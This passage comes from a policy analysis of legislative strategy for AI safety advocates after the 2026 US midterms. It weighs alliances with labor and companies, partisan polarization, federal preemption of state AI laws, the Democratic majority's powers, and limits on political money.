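Some advocates want to go further and treat AI safety as part of a broader fight against corporate power. One of them is a former manager of Zohran Mamdani's campaign for New York mayor who now advises Guardrails Alliance and writes on the forum LessWrong as themayadecline. Their post *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (2026) argues that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction would also cut AI companies' profits, so the companies will resist it as other companies resisted unions. It concludes that safety advocates should use the labor movement's message and tactics, and also back laws on job losses and chatbots in schools.

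But the allies may want different laws. A ban on data centers puts no duties on AI developers. A legislator could vote for one, tell voters she has been tough on AI, and never take up audits. The organizers in Pennsylvania want a jobs guarantee and a tax on AI companies, and adding those demands to a safety bill would lose it most of its Republican votes.

Safety groups could back protections for electricity customers in return for help with an audit bill. Keeping the two measures in separate bills would let a Republican vote for one without the other. Limits on data centers may also help directly if they slow the growth of computing power, which some safety advocates want. They would help less if companies built abroad.

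Critics also fear that if Democrats and progressive groups adopt AI safety as their cause, Republicans will turn against it. On the same forum, garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, replies that this does not happen when a cause is popular. He gives several examples:

- Trump retreated on tariffs and on his immigration crackdown in Minneapolis under fierce partisan criticism, because both were unpopular.
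- Criticism from Republicans did not make President Biden want a looser border policy.
- Many conservatives agreed with Bernie Sanders when he criticized Flock, a company that sells surveillance cameras, though they said they disliked him.

He concludes that funders should pay for partisan groups on the left and also for right-wing groups that focus on AI risk.

His examples suggest only that a president may give way when his own policy becomes unpopular. They do not show that members of Congress will vote for a bill they associate with the other party. As Grumbach found, the parties split more sharply over health insurance and the environment after 2000, even though many of the policies involved were popular. Popularity probably reduces the risk of partisan support for AI safety without removing it. The risk is smallest if Republicans such as Obernolte remain the public face of some bills.

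Voters' concern about AI is also easy to overstate. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than cited AI and data centers. A candidate whom voters agree with on prices but not on AI can still win.

### State laws as a bargaining chip

Each new state law gives AI companies another reason to want a single federal standard, and safety advocates can ask for binding duties in exchange. The offers in Congress improved as states acted, from a moratorium on state laws alone in 2025 to the audits in the FRONTIER Act. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were regulating AI more, six months after the president warned them not to.

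Many advocates reject the trade. Roll Call reports that Brad Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" and argues that states have protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, set a condition that a bill could in principle meet: "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

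Steinhauser's test depends on how long preemption lasts. Suppose state laws would provide protection worth 5 out of 10 next year and gain a point each year until they reach 10. A federal law would provide 6 immediately but stay at 6, and states couldn't add to it.

| Length of preemption | Total protection from state laws | Total protection from the federal law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11 | 12 |
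| 3 years | 18 | 18 |
| 5 years | 35 | 30 |
| 10 years | 85 | 60 |

With these numbers, a three-year limit like the one in the June draft would be a fair trade, but a ten-year limit would be a bad one. If the Justice Department's lawsuits or pressure from the White House kept state laws at 5, the federal law would be better however long the limit lasted. It would also be better if it included a power no state has, such as ordering a company to pause a dangerous model. The answer therefore depends on how fast advocates expect states to move, and few of them state this when they argue about preemption. A temporary limit is also risky because a later Congress may extend it.

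State AI laws give safety advocates less bargaining power if Washington can remove them without offering anything in return, so EPIC's legal challenges matter even to advocates who would accept a deal. EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. If courts agree, only Congress could remove those laws, and companies would have to bargain.

Advocates would also lose some of their partners if they traded away state laws. The AFL-CIO and the ACLU oppose preemption for reasons that have little to do with frontier models, such as protecting workers and civil rights. Safety groups that accepted it might win support from the companies and a few Republicans, but they could lose the broad alliance that beat the moratorium. They could keep more of their partners by giving up only state rules on how companies develop and test the largest models, and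 leaving states free to regulate children's use of chatbots and the use of AI in hiring and housing.

### Working with companies that accept rules

If some AI companies support a rule, others find it harder to argue that it's impossible to follow. Two days after the midterms, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Hashim says companies had begun to tone down their opposition before the vote.

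Advocates may gain more from the support of companies that use AI, or suffer from it, than from those that build it. Lorenz's diversity score counts industries, not companies, so a second or third AI developer on a bill's side adds nothing to the score. The AI industry would also still count among the opponents as long as any developer opposed the bill. An insurer that has to price AI risks, a bank worried about cyberattacks and a record label worried about copying would each add a new industry.

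Companies also tend to support the version of a rule that they find tolerable. The Guardrails Alliance adviser calls the bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 "milquetoast" and argues that the company's stock market listing makes profit its main goal. On this view, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will remain an ally once a bill would seriously limit its power. Anthropic has funded candidates who support audits, which is evidence against the strongest form of that view, but audits may be only a small burden on the company. A clearer test would be whether Anthropic lobbies for a rule that could delay one of its own models.

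Advocates disagree about which coalitions work partly because they have different goals. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a debate between people who want to persuade all developers to stop advancing AI and people who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. Advocates who want responsible developers to lead have good reason to work with those companies and to avoid rules that would slow them more than their rivals. Those who want everyone to stop will eventually see every developer as an opponent. Both groups can support incident reports and audits in 2027, but they will probably disagree about a power to pause models, because a pause would also stop the responsible developers.

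Advocates can work with a company without giving it a say over the whole bill. They can publish the terms they want before negotiating, welcome any company that accepts a particular clause, and refuse to drop other clauses in return. They would get fewer endorsements that way, but critics would find it harder to claim that a company wrote the bill.

### Relying on the Democratic majority

The right sponsor helps a bill more than anything else. Lorenz estimates that a bill from a majority-party member of the committee that handles it has about 12 times the odds of committee action as one from a minority-party member who is not on the committee. A bill with a 5% chance under the minority-party sponsor would have a 39% chance under the majority-party one. The diversity of a bill's supporters made a clear difference only for majority-party bills, so advocates need both the right sponsor and a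 diverse coalition.

Democrats can also use powers that need no Republican votes. Franzen (2026) points out in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that, besides investigating, they can block presidential nominees and bargain over spending. For example, senators could refuse to confirm a nominee to run the agency that oversees the Commerce Department's AI testing office until the administration agreed to publish test results, and the president could not veto their refusal.

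Some advocates worry that if they rely on one party, the other will repeal the resulting law as soon as it can, and Maltzman and Shipan's findings on narrow coalitions support that concern. The problem is less pressing for now because Democrats can't pass an AI law alone while President Trump is in office. He can veto a bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Democrats can still decide which bill the two parties argue over, and a strict opening text has some value in itself.

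Democrats could pass an AI safety law without Republican votes in 2029 if they win the presidency and keep Congress. Advocates would have to choose between a stricter law that Republicans might repeal and a weaker one that Republicans helped write. Repeal would be difficult, though, because a Republican majority would need 60 Senate votes in most cases. Companies that had already built their testing around the law might not ask for repeal.

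Before then, closeness to the Democrats makes it harder to pass a bill, which needs votes from Republican senators. They are less likely to trust groups that spent the autumn defeating their colleagues. Funding conservative groups that work on AI risk, as garrison recommends, would preserve some contacts with those senators.

### Limits on political money

Advocates could also try to reduce the industry's political spending instead of matching it. In Gill and Lipsmeyer's model, both parties may welcome a ban on donations when donations give neither an edge. The two AI networks nearly fit that description, having together spent about $28.5 million supporting Democrats and $25.8 million supporting Republicans in 2026. Members of both parties have also now seen how much outside money can be spent against them in a primary.

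Much of the money from outside the networks went to groups tied to Trump, which upsets the balance between the parties. He therefore has good reason to veto a limit that his party's leaders might otherwise accept. The safety side also depends on the kind of money it would be asking Congress to restrict. Axios reports that Guardrails Alliance campaigns against what it sees as AI billionaires' efforts to buy elections while running its own super PAC.

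The courts are a bigger obstacle to limiting super PAC money than either party is, because their rulings prevent Congress from banning super PACs the way it banned soft money. In 2024, Maine voters approved a $5,000 limit on donations to super PACs, but a federal judge blocked it in 2025.

Disclosure has a better chance, because the Supreme Court has upheld it even while striking down spending limits. Congress could require nonprofits to name the donors behind any large transfer to a super PAC. Among the AI networks, this would expose the safety side's donors far more than the industry's, because most of the safety side's super PAC money comes from unnamed donors. If the law also covered issue ads, industry nonprofits such as Build American AI would have to reveal who pays for theirs. Safety advocates could offer to disclose their donors first, but some of those donors would probably stop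 giving.
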